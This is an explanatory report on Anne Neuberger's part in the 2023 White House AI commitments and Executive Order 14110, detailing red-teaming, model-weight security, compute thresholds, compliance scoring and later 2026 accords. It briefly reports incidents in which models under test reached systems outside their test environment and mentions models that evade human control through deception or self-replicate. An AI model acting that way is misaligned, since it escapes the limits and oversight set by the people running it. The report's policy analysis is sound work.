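# Anne Neuberger and the security provisions of the Biden administration's AI commitments and Executive Order 14110

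## Who was Anne Neuberger, and what part did she have in Biden's AI policy?

Anne Neuberger is an American national security official who served as deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology from January 2021 to January 2025. She was the first person to hold the post, and worked under Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates national security policy across agencies. Two documents from those years set out what the administration wanted from the AI industry. The first was the voluntary commitments, eight pledges on safety, security and trust that seven AI companies made at the White House on July 21, 2023, and eight more companies made that September. The second was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.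 Neuberger contributed to the order, and she was talking to AI companies about security before either document appeared. She did not lead the work, and no public account identifies any part of either text as hers.

Neuberger spent most of her earlier career at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. She joined in 2009, after running technology and operations at a financial services firm and spending a White House fellowship at the Pentagon. As the agency's first chief risk officer, she set up its risk management system and, according to the Hoover Institution, rebuilt relations with companies and foreign partners after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified files to journalists in 2013. She then helped run the agency's intelligence operations, before founding and leading its Cybersecurity Directorate,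 which had 4,000 people and opened the NSA's first unclassified centre for sharing threat information with private companies. Her later approach to AI firms looks much like her work at the directorate.

AI was one part of Neuberger's wide portfolio at the White House. In Axios' *Biden cyber legacy defined by AI, China and software security* (2025), an interview as she left office, she named China, AI and software liability (making software firms answer for security flaws in their products) as the three "tentpoles" of her office's work. She also spent much of her four years dealing with ransomware and attacks on pipelines and water systems. She left on January 17, 2025, then became a lecturer at Stanford University and a visiting fellow at its Hoover Institution, a policy research centre. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took her on as a senior adviser in August 2025 and announced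 in June 2026 that she would join full time. Columbia SIPA's *Anne Neuberger*, a profile by her old graduate school, lists her as a general partner and head of global affairs at the firm.

### What the government was asking for, and what it could order

Red-teaming, which appears in both documents, means testing a system as an attacker or misuser would, to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Testers might try to get a chatbot to produce working malware or advice on growing a pathogen, so that the developer can address the weakness before release. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), noted that many AI companies already did this.

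Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing time, but the weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach. AI companies face this risk because some engineers need to open the weight files for their work, and a firewall does little to stop them from misusing that access.

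An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. A president can use one to set deadlines for agencies, have them write standards, and change how they buy and use technology. The president cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and can use one to put a duty on a private company only where the law already gives the president that power. The next president can cancel an order with a signature. Under Biden's order, the administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make leading AI developers share safety test results with the government.

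Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said on a podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024) that the administration had no authority to mandate watermarks (marks that identify AI-generated content), to make companies tell the public what data they train on, or to require that AI systems be more secure. He said that what the government could compel was "ultimately a congressional question".

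Some critics thought the order had already gone too far. Chilson told a House oversight committee that the order's obligations on developers of large models, and on the suppliers of their computing power, were new regulation imposed without Congress (*Chilson Testimony*, 2024). Buchanan, however, described the administration's approach as a light touch at a CSIS think-tank event that December (*International AI Policy*, 2024). The shortage of legal authority helps to explain why the White House began by asking companies for promises.

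### From April to October 2023

At the end of April 2023, industry leaders invited Neuberger to a private meeting held alongside RSA, a large cybersecurity conference in San Francisco. Executives from OpenAI and Microsoft attended. According to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*, she urged the companies to consider watermarking what their systems generate, to be more open about their models and training data, and to share good practices with each other. The account relies on one unnamed administration official. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond.

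On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House, and Biden dropped in. One of the three subjects was how to protect AI systems from malicious actors and attacks. That was Neuberger's field, but the White House (2023) did not include her in its list of participants. The list includes Sullivan, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. Every official on the list outranked Neuberger, so her absence is weak evidence about her part in the preparations.

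About a month later, she described the government's security work with AI firms in a CyberScoop podcast interview, *Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats*. "We hosted key firms for classified cybersecurity briefings," she said. Such briefings let officials share intelligence about attackers that they will not publish. Detailed discussions followed on good cybersecurity practice and ways of dealing with insider threats, and the government offered the firms further help. Neuberger did not name the firms or say when the briefings took place or who gave them, and her "we" could mean her own office, the NSC or the government as a whole.

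Other sources lend some support to her account. The official who spoke to FedScoop in May said that the White House often arranged for AI executives to meet government experts on cybersecurity and other subjects. Asked in the spring of 2024 about foreign spies who target AI developers, Buchanan said in The Cipher Brief's *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats* that the government had encouraged and worked with firms on their defences "at a reasonably high level". He added that American companies carry much of the burden of defending themselves.

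In the same June interview, Neuberger described the May meeting as a discussion of "a set of voluntary controls", so she knew of the plan and was explaining it in public some weeks before any company signed on. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on July 21. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that the commitments included safeguards against insider threats and spending on cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights.

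The briefings may have led to that pledge, since insider threats came up in both. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, discusses the two together. It notes that senior officials had warned of attempts by China and other adversaries to steal AI models, and interprets the briefings as an effort to prevent such thefts. But Neuberger did not mention model weights in the interview, and there is no public evidence that a briefing changed what any company was willing to sign.

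Her requests in April raise the same difficulty. The July pledges included both watermarking and the sharing of good practice, but watermarking was not her idea alone. Lynne Parker, formerly the White House's top AI official, publicly proposed it in May, and FedScoop found some consensus on it among technologists in government and industry. The evidence shows only that Neuberger pressed for it early and directly.

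The executive order came three months after the first commitments. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) describes months of meetings before the drafting and a last session on October 26, when Biden and his aides went over the text for 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. The administration presented the order as a continuation of the July pledges, and did so again in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Buchanan told The Cipher Brief that the government was using the Defense Production Act to make sure companies ran the safety tests they had said they would run.

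### Who led the work, and who contributed

A Politico profile says that Reed led the order and that his office drafted the commitments with the companies. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* also credits him with leading the government-wide effort behind both documents, though it is an announcement by his later employer and may be generous to him. The text of the order is consistent with these accounts. Section 12 made the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's post, chair of a new White House AI Council. Under Section 4.8, the same official and the national security advisor were to oversee work on a separate memorandum about AI and national security.

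Buchanan became special adviser in June 2023, after the meeting with the chief executives and a month before the first commitments. He had been the NSC's director for technology and national security, and he now worked from the office of the White House chief of staff, where Reed was deputy. He told the Washington AI Network that the president and vice president raised the need for commitments in May, and that "we then worked with" the companies, which came back with their pledges in July. He also called Elizabeth Kelly, a White House colleague who later ran the government's AI Safety Institute, a key partner in the order.

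Sullivan took part at a more senior level. He attended the May meeting, and former president Barack Obama gave his advice on the order through him, Reed and Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, according to NBC News reporting that TheBlaze summarised. An Obama aide said in Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* that Obama had also consulted company leaders, campaigners and academics. A year later, Sullivan presented the finished security memorandum in a speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), in which he thanked his NSC staff for their work.

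Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules Can Draw on Approach to Cyber, White House Adviser Says* (January 2024) reported that Neuberger had "played a key role in the White House response to AI" and described her as "involved in crafting" the order. WIRED credited her office, rather than Neuberger personally, with a major role in shaping it. Neither claim comes with an example of what she or her staff contributed.

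This is all consistent with Reed having led. For a large executive order, one office is normally in charge of the text, while many others supply material, argue over it and clear it. This unusually broad order covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers' rights as well as security, and Buchanan told CSIS that it dealt with "some national security, but not a ton". Neuberger's cyber office on the NSC probably did a great deal of work on the security parts and had little to do with most of the document, though this is an inference from her portfolio.

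Other parts of the NSC besides her office also dealt with AI. Buchanan named himself, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire among the people behind the October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China. So a statement that the NSC shaped an AI policy would not, on its own, show that Neuberger did.

Her later biographies are consistent with her having been a contributor to Executive Order 14110. The Hoover Institution calls her "a principal architect" of several presidential documents, among them a 2021 order on cybersecurity, a memorandum on quantum computing and the cybersecurity order of January 2025, but it doesn't list the AI order. The omission proves nothing by itself, because the list opens with the word "including" and Trump had revoked the AI order by the time Hoover published it. Columbia SIPA's summary of her White House work doesn't mention AI. Axios wrote that she "spearheaded"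 the January 2025 order, a stronger word than anyone seems to have used about her part in the AI order. In the same interview, she singled out the AI order's use of AI for cyber defence.

Neuberger claimed even less credit for the commitments. In VOA's *White House Hopes to Lead Global Charge in ‘Promise, Peril’*, she referred to watermarking as one of the pledges "that the president negotiated". Officials usually credit the president, so the remark doesn't show who did the negotiating.

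The strongest evidence of Neuberger's personal involvement therefore concerns her dealings with companies. It covers the April meeting and, if her "we" included herself, the briefings. Only two descriptions of her role in the order exist, and both are general. No public account links her to the drafting of any particular clause, including those on red-teaming and model weights. The drafts and internal memos that might show what she contributed are presidential records, which the public cannot request under the Presidential Records Act until January 2030 at the earliest.

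## What did the July 2023 commitments ask companies to do about security?

On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed to the eight pledges in a three-page White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Three of the pledges concern security in the ordinary sense: red-teaming new models, protecting model weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The White House grouped the pledges under safety, security and trust, with red-teaming under safety and only the other two under security. But it used these labels loosely, and when eight more companies joined in September, its announcement described the red-teaming pledge as "internal and external security testing".

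### What the companies promised

The red-teaming pledge applies to every major public release of a new model within the document's scope. Companies promised to test these models themselves and to bring in independent experts, with "significant attention" to five areas:

- whether the model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
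- what the model can do when it uses tools or interacts with other systems, including physical ones
- whether the model can make copies of itself
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination

The entry on cyber capabilities allows that a company might reasonably leave a model's skill at finding software flaws in a product, because that skill also helps defenders. The pledge covers only public releases, so a company could use a powerful model in-house for months without red-teaming it and still keep the pledge.

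Under a separate pledge on public reporting, companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing for significant new models. They could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible, but the public may learn less about the tests most important to national security than about others. Companies also promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

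To protect unreleased weights, each company promised to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to run an insider threat detection programme, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The pledge contains no technical standard. The insider programme has to match whatever the company already does for its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", so a careless company promised much less than one that guarded its secrets well.

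According to the September announcement, the White House followed the chief executives' meeting in May with another on cybersecurity threats and good practice, "at the companies' request". This fits Neuberger's account of briefing AI firms, although the announcement doesn't mention her or call the meeting classified. The request also suggests that at least some companies wanted the government's help with security before they promised anything, which weakens the case that officials talked them into the weights pledge.

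The pledge on outside reports builds on the bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws and reporting them responsibly. Software companies have long used bug bounties for conventional flaws, such as a way to log in without a password. The pledge also covers "unsafe behaviors", which could include a chatbot giving weapons advice when someone phrases the request cleverly. A company could meet the pledge by setting up a bounty, contest or prize for its AI systems, or by adding those systems to an existing bug bounty.

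### Which models the pledges covered

Pledges that mention particular models apply only to new, more powerful ones. In July, this meant models beyond the "current industry frontier," or more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. For the September signers, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead covered models more powerful than the signer's own most advanced model.

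Suppose that in late 2023 a company whose best model was well below GPT-4 finished a new one halfway between the two. The July wording would not cover the new model, because GPT-4 was already on the market and more powerful, so the company could release it without red-teaming it or giving its weights special protection. The September wording would cover it, because it is more powerful than any model the company had made before. The company would then have to test it, protect its weights and reward people who report its flaws.

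The White House did not explain the change, but it may have dropped the July clause because few of the companies on the September list were trying to beat GPT-4. The list consisted of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Under the July clause, most of them would have promised almost nothing about their own models.

The July wording can cover models that the September wording leaves out. The September test refers to the best model a company has "produced", whether or not the company has released it. If a lab kept its strongest model in-house and released a weaker one that still beat every rival on the market, only the July wording would cover the weaker model.

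Read strictly, both clauses also exclude models that were already on sale. OpenAI's promise to guard the weights of "models in scope" therefore did not cover GPT-4, though OpenAI had obvious commercial reasons to guard GPT-4's weights anyway. The July wording is also ambiguous, because the "current" frontier could mean the frontier in July 2023, which leading models have since easily surpassed, or the frontier on the day of each release. Under the second reading, a company whose models were always slightly behind the best would never have a model in scope.

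The September version also loosened the red-teaming pledge. Companies had to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming had to be consistent with privacy laws and contracts. The wording on weights and bounties stayed the same.

### Objections, and the White House's answer

The most obvious weakness is that nobody was responsible for checking whether companies complied, and the commitments set no penalty if they didn't. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call this a key design flaw. They also found much of the wording too vague to test, such as a promise to conduct red-teaming that does not specify how much is enough.

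The pledges also did not connect test results to decisions about release. A company could find that its new model gave useful help with growing a pathogen, publish a summary that left out sensitive details, and release the model anyway without violating the wording of the pledge. The introduction to the July document describes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but it defines that duty as testing, assessing risks and publishing the results, and names no result that should stop a release.

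The pledges gave equally little guidance on when a company should publish its weights. This mattered in July 2023 because Meta, one of the signers, was letting outsiders download the weights of its Llama models. The security pledge covers "unsanctioned release", so a release that the company approves cannot breach it. The September announcement went slightly further. In it, companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which leaves each company to decide which risks count and how much. A release is also hard to reverse, because the company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

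In its July document, the White House called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing AI's risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. In September it called them a "bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was coming. The companies said they intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

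This is a fair answer to the complaint about enforcement, because the administration had little legal power to compel AI companies. Three months later, it used some of that power to make reporting mandatory for the largest models. The answer is weaker on vagueness. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could have published a report six months after signing, listing what they had done about each pledge. The White House could have asked for that in July 2023 without a new law.

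### How far companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to find out. They scored 16 companies, the original 15 plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight pledges into 30 items, using the document's own words. A company scored one on an item if its own published material, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described, and zero otherwise. News reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately assigned all 480 scores and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

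The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The July signers averaged 69% and the September signers about 45%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023.

The three security pledges did worse than the average:

| Pledge | What a company had to show in public | Average score | Companies with no points |
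|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Tests by its own staff; tests by outsiders; coverage of all the listed risks | 35% | 6 of 16 |
| Protecting weights | Cybersecurity for weights; an insider threat programme; access only for staff who need it | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 of 16 |
| Outside reports of flaws | A bounty, contest or prize; AI systems in an existing bug bounty | 34% | 8 of 16 |

The study gives two averages for weight security because Palantir, a data analytics company, gets zero in the main text and full marks in the tables. Weight security is the lowest-scoring of the eight pledges with either average. Leaving Palantir aside, Anthropic was the only company whose published policies showed that it had an insider risk programme. The companies have said very little about whether the government's briefings changed how they deal with insider threats.

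A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to disclose their security measures, and a firm has good reason not to describe its defences to potential attackers. The scoring was also strict. Anthropic lost the point for restricting access because its policy described access management tools without stating that they limited who could reach the weights. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't develop their own models and may have had few weights to protect. The researchers concede much of this, but reply that each of the three points was earned by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without helping a thief. That seems right, and the 17% is good evidence that the public cannot check the pledge, but it is poor evidence of how secure the weights are.

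A company's silence about bounties is stronger evidence that it didn't keep the pledge, since a bounty attracts few reports if nobody knows about it. But the study's scoring makes compliance look worse than it was. The pledge lets a company either set up a new scheme or add AI to an existing one, while the study awards one point for each. Adobe, for instance, got only half marks after adding Firefly, its image generator, to its bug bounty. If either is enough, as the wording implies, all seven July signers kept this pledge and Adobe was the only later signer to do so. Salesforce, which cited its bug bounty as evidence but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems, was among the companies that scored zero.

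For red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the list. Amazon described several rounds of testing but gave no sign that it had tested for self-replication or tool use. This omission matters because Amazon signed the July version, which doesn't include the qualifier "where relevant". It would matter less for Adobe, whose image generator hardly needs a test for self-replication.

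High scores can also be misleading. The watermarking pledge averaged 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got full credit automatically. Companies may also have been doing what they promised before they signed. Red-teaming was common before the pledges, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers scored well because the pledges matched the way they already worked. An earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review is broadly consistent with this. A year after the first signing, she asked the seven July companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and less on information sharing and outside reports.

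### The 2026 accord

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the voluntary pledges stayed in place because they were the companies' own promises. On September 29, 2026, his administration obtained a new set of pledges, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is its term for AI). Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the July 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft, while Reed's office had led the drafting in 2023.

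The accord is mainly about who checks the companies, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor what their models can do during training and after release, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The 2023 pledges had nothing like the last three layers, and they tied red-teaming to public release.

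The 2023 weights pledge was meant to keep intruders and disloyal staff away from the model. Under the accord, companies should also prevent their models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment. Mascellino's summary of the four layers does not include theft of weights.

Enforcement has changed little since 2023. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, a much weaker position than the Biden White House's statement that new laws would be necessary. Rugaber and colleagues also note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised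 them.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

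## What did Executive Order 14110 require on security?

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government how they tested the models and protected the weights, but it did not require any company to reach a particular level of security. It also set deadlines for federal agencies to write testing guidelines, assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure (systems such as pipelines, water, power and banking whose failure would harm the country), and try out AI in the government's own cyber defences. Agencies completed most of their tasks under the order in its first year. The companies' duty to report lasted about a year, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

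### Guidelines for testing

Most of the security provisions are in Section 4 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, 270 days to produce guidelines on red-teaming. In the same period, NIST had to extend its framework for managing AI risks and its advice on secure software development to cover newer kinds of AI. It also had to start developing ways to measure harmful AI abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology.

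The order gave the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 270 days to plan its own tools for testing AI models. The tools had to assess whether a model could produce information that helped someone threaten infrastructure or energy supplies, or make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They had to work for models expected soon as well as those already available.

Companies did not have to follow NIST's guidelines when building their models, but the next section of the order required the largest developers to report the results of tests based on those guidelines.

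### Reports from developers

Section 4.2 affected AI companies most directly. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to develop them. The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, that find and exploit software flaws automatically, or that evade human control through deception. Models with safeguards against such uses still counted. This was sensible because someone who steals the weights can often train the safeguards away.

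Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their training of such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and the physical and cyber defences around them
- how the models did in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer

Until NIST's guidelines were ready, the third item included any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list is close to the one in the July 2023 pledges. But the interim clause covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it. Similarly, a company with poor defences around its weights could comply by describing those defences accurately. The order went further than the pledges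 because a government department would see the answers and could press a company about them, though the public would not see them.

The administration could compel these reports under the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The act is best known for letting a president move military orders to the front of a factory's queue, but it also lets the government demand information from companies. The Commerce Department has long used that power to survey industries that the armed forces depend on, and a company that wilfully refuses can face prosecution. Section 4.2 cites national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure, which the act includes in its definition of national defence. The power to demand information does not include a power to set security standards, so the order could require a company to describe its defences but not to improve them.

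Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. This provision relied on a separate law on national emergencies. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### The computing threshold

Nobody can know for certain what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for capability until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as an addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

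Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs are well below the theoretical speed, so several weeks is more realistic.

A common rule of thumb gives the operations needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to adjust the parameters afterwards. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

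6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25

This is less than a third of the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model. The same model would have to be trained on more than 33 trillion tokens to exceed it. The threshold was probably above any model on the market in October 2023, and the administration was aiming at the next generation.

Since then, developers have learned to get much more from the same amount of computing. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new standards for capability, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He thinks training compute is no longer a good enough guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The LessWrong post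 *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and reward. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

If the order's default threshold were still in force, most of the year's Claude models would not have triggered a report, though they are far more capable than anything the drafters could have tested in 2023. The drafters anticipated part of this problem and required Commerce to update the criteria regularly. But if Commerce had forgotten to update them, or lost the argument for doing so, the rule would have covered fewer and fewer of the dangerous models.

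Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. That threshold would cover the 500-billion-parameter model above. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change would probably affect it more than most of them. He can't be sure, because the leading labs generally keep their training figures secret.

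A lower threshold would also cover more developers, including some whose models are harmless, and it would have to fall again as methods improved. Compute still has one clear advantage over tests of ability, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. It therefore works best as a first filter, with tests of the model used to decide what happens next. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

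### Did the order stretch a wartime law?

Critics objected most to the use of the Defense Production Act. The Act's power to collect information exists so that the government can learn whether industry can supply what national defence needs. Asking whether a commercial chatbot helps people make biological weapons seems to serve a different purpose, and reports "on an ongoing basis" look more like regulation than a survey. Chilson made a version of this argument when he complained to Congress that the order imposed new regulation without a vote. Critics also thought the order burdened developers, with some reason, because a company had to report once it was "demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model and the order did not explain what would demonstrate intent.

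Defenders of the order can argue from the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence. If the armed forces and power grid operators are going to rely on AI, the government has a defence reason to find out whether the leading models are reliable and whether a foreign spy could steal them. Defenders can also point out that companies did not need permission to train or release a model. The high threshold meant that few companies had to report, and the biggest of these had already promised to do the testing.

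The defenders have the better argument about the burden, since a company that can afford to train a model of that size can afford to write reports about it. The legal question is harder, and no court ruled on it before the order was revoked. The order's best legal defence is that it only required companies to provide information, which is also a reason not to expect too much from it.

### Critical infrastructure and government networks

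Section 4.3, which Neuberger thought people overlooked, dealt with infrastructure. The agencies responsible for each sector had 90 days to assess how AI might make that sector's systems more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then had to work NIST's risk framework and other security advice into guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators.

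Finally, within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the national security advisor and the White House budget director were to coordinate agencies' efforts to make all or part of them mandatory. This could have become the order's strongest security measure because it would have bound the companies that run power stations and water systems, but each agency needed the legal power to impose such rules. The order could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to consider doing the same.

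The order also required the Defense Department and DHS to each run a pilot project using AI, such as large language models, to find and fix flaws in important government software and networks. The Defense Department was responsible for military and intelligence systems, and DHS for civilian ones. Both had to report what they found and fixed to the national security advisor. Section 4.3 is the part of the order closest to Neuberger's field, and it gave two jobs to Sullivan, her superior. It does not mention her post, so it is weak evidence of what she did.

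Section 4.4 required studies of how AI might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a system for screening orders for custom-made DNA. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on powerful models whose weights anyone can download, but the order did not restrict their release. Section 4.8 called for a separate memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work.

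### What agencies carried out

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed all the actions due by then, more than a hundred, on schedule. The table lists each deadline, counted from October 30, 2023, next to what the administration reported.

| Section | Task | Deadline | Reported by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | NIST guidelines | July 26, 2024 | Frameworks published for generative AI and dual-use foundation models |
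| 4.1 | Energy Department testing tools | July 26, 2024 | Tools in use to test models for nuclear risks |
| 4.2 | Reports from developers | January 28, 2024 | Companies had reported test results, training plans and clusters |
| 4.3 | Infrastructure risk assessments | January 28, 2024, then yearly | Assessments done across all sectors |
| 4.3 | Treasury report on AI security for banks | March 28, 2024 | Published |
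| 4.3 | Guidelines for infrastructure operators | April 27, 2024 | Published |
| 4.3 | Steps to make the guidelines mandatory | 240 days after the guidelines | None listed |
| 4.3 | AI pilots on government systems | April 27, 2024; results by July 26 | Both pilots done; no results given |
| 4.4 | DNA screening framework | April 27, 2024 | Finished; a condition of federal research funding from 2025 |
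| 4.6 | Report on downloadable weights | July 26, 2024 | Published |
| 4.8 | Draft security memorandum | July 26, 2024 | Biden issued the final version on October 24 |

The administration was assessing its own work here, and finishing a task on time doesn't prove it was done well. The pilots are the clearest example. The order asked for a description of the flaws that AI had found and fixed, but the public summary did not say how many there were. The memorandum's late date is less of a problem than it looks, because the July deadline was for sending Biden a draft.

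Two important measures were left unfinished. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter. Companies were already sending reports under the Defense Production Act, and the rule would have put them on a regular schedule, but it never took effect. The planned mandates for infrastructure were not completed either. If DHS finished its guidelines exactly on the deadline, the 240 days allowed for the mandates ended on December 23, 2024, four weeks before Biden left office.

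The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) went further than the order on theft, stating that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and listing insider threats and cyber espionage among their methods. It gave NSC staff and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies 90 days to review whether intelligence priorities adequately covered these threats. The deadline fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump took office. The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing.

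Biden signed another relevant order, on cybersecurity, on January 16, 2025. Axios reported that Neuberger led this one, and cited both it and the 2023 order as examples of the administration's work to use AI for cyber defence. The 2025 order's AI provisions included a pilot in which the Energy Department would use AI to help defend the energy sector. Trump left the order in place when he took office but cut back its AI section that June.

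President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the requirements that the Commerce Department collect reports from developers and that agencies repeat the infrastructure assessments each year. Companies could still use the guidelines NIST had already published. The revocation also did not cancel the October memorandum, which was a separate document.

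### Trump's order of June 2026

Less than a year and a half later, Trump signed an order that again dealt with the dangers of the most advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), but Trump withdrew it in May over concerns about competition with China.

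Biden's order required companies to submit reports, while participation under Trump's 2026 order is voluntary. A company that takes part gives the government access to the model itself, so officials need not rely on the company's account of its own tests. The 2026 order's conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's access, and it does not call for companies to report how they protect their weights. Neither order created a licensing system, and Trump's explicitly rules out using its provisions to create one.

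By October 2024, the AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with two leading developers and begun testing major models before release, on a voluntary basis. Arnold & Porter therefore overstate the change when they describe the newer scheme, which is also voluntary, as putting the government into the development process for the first time. The newer scheme does give a larger role to the NSA, Neuberger's former agency. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

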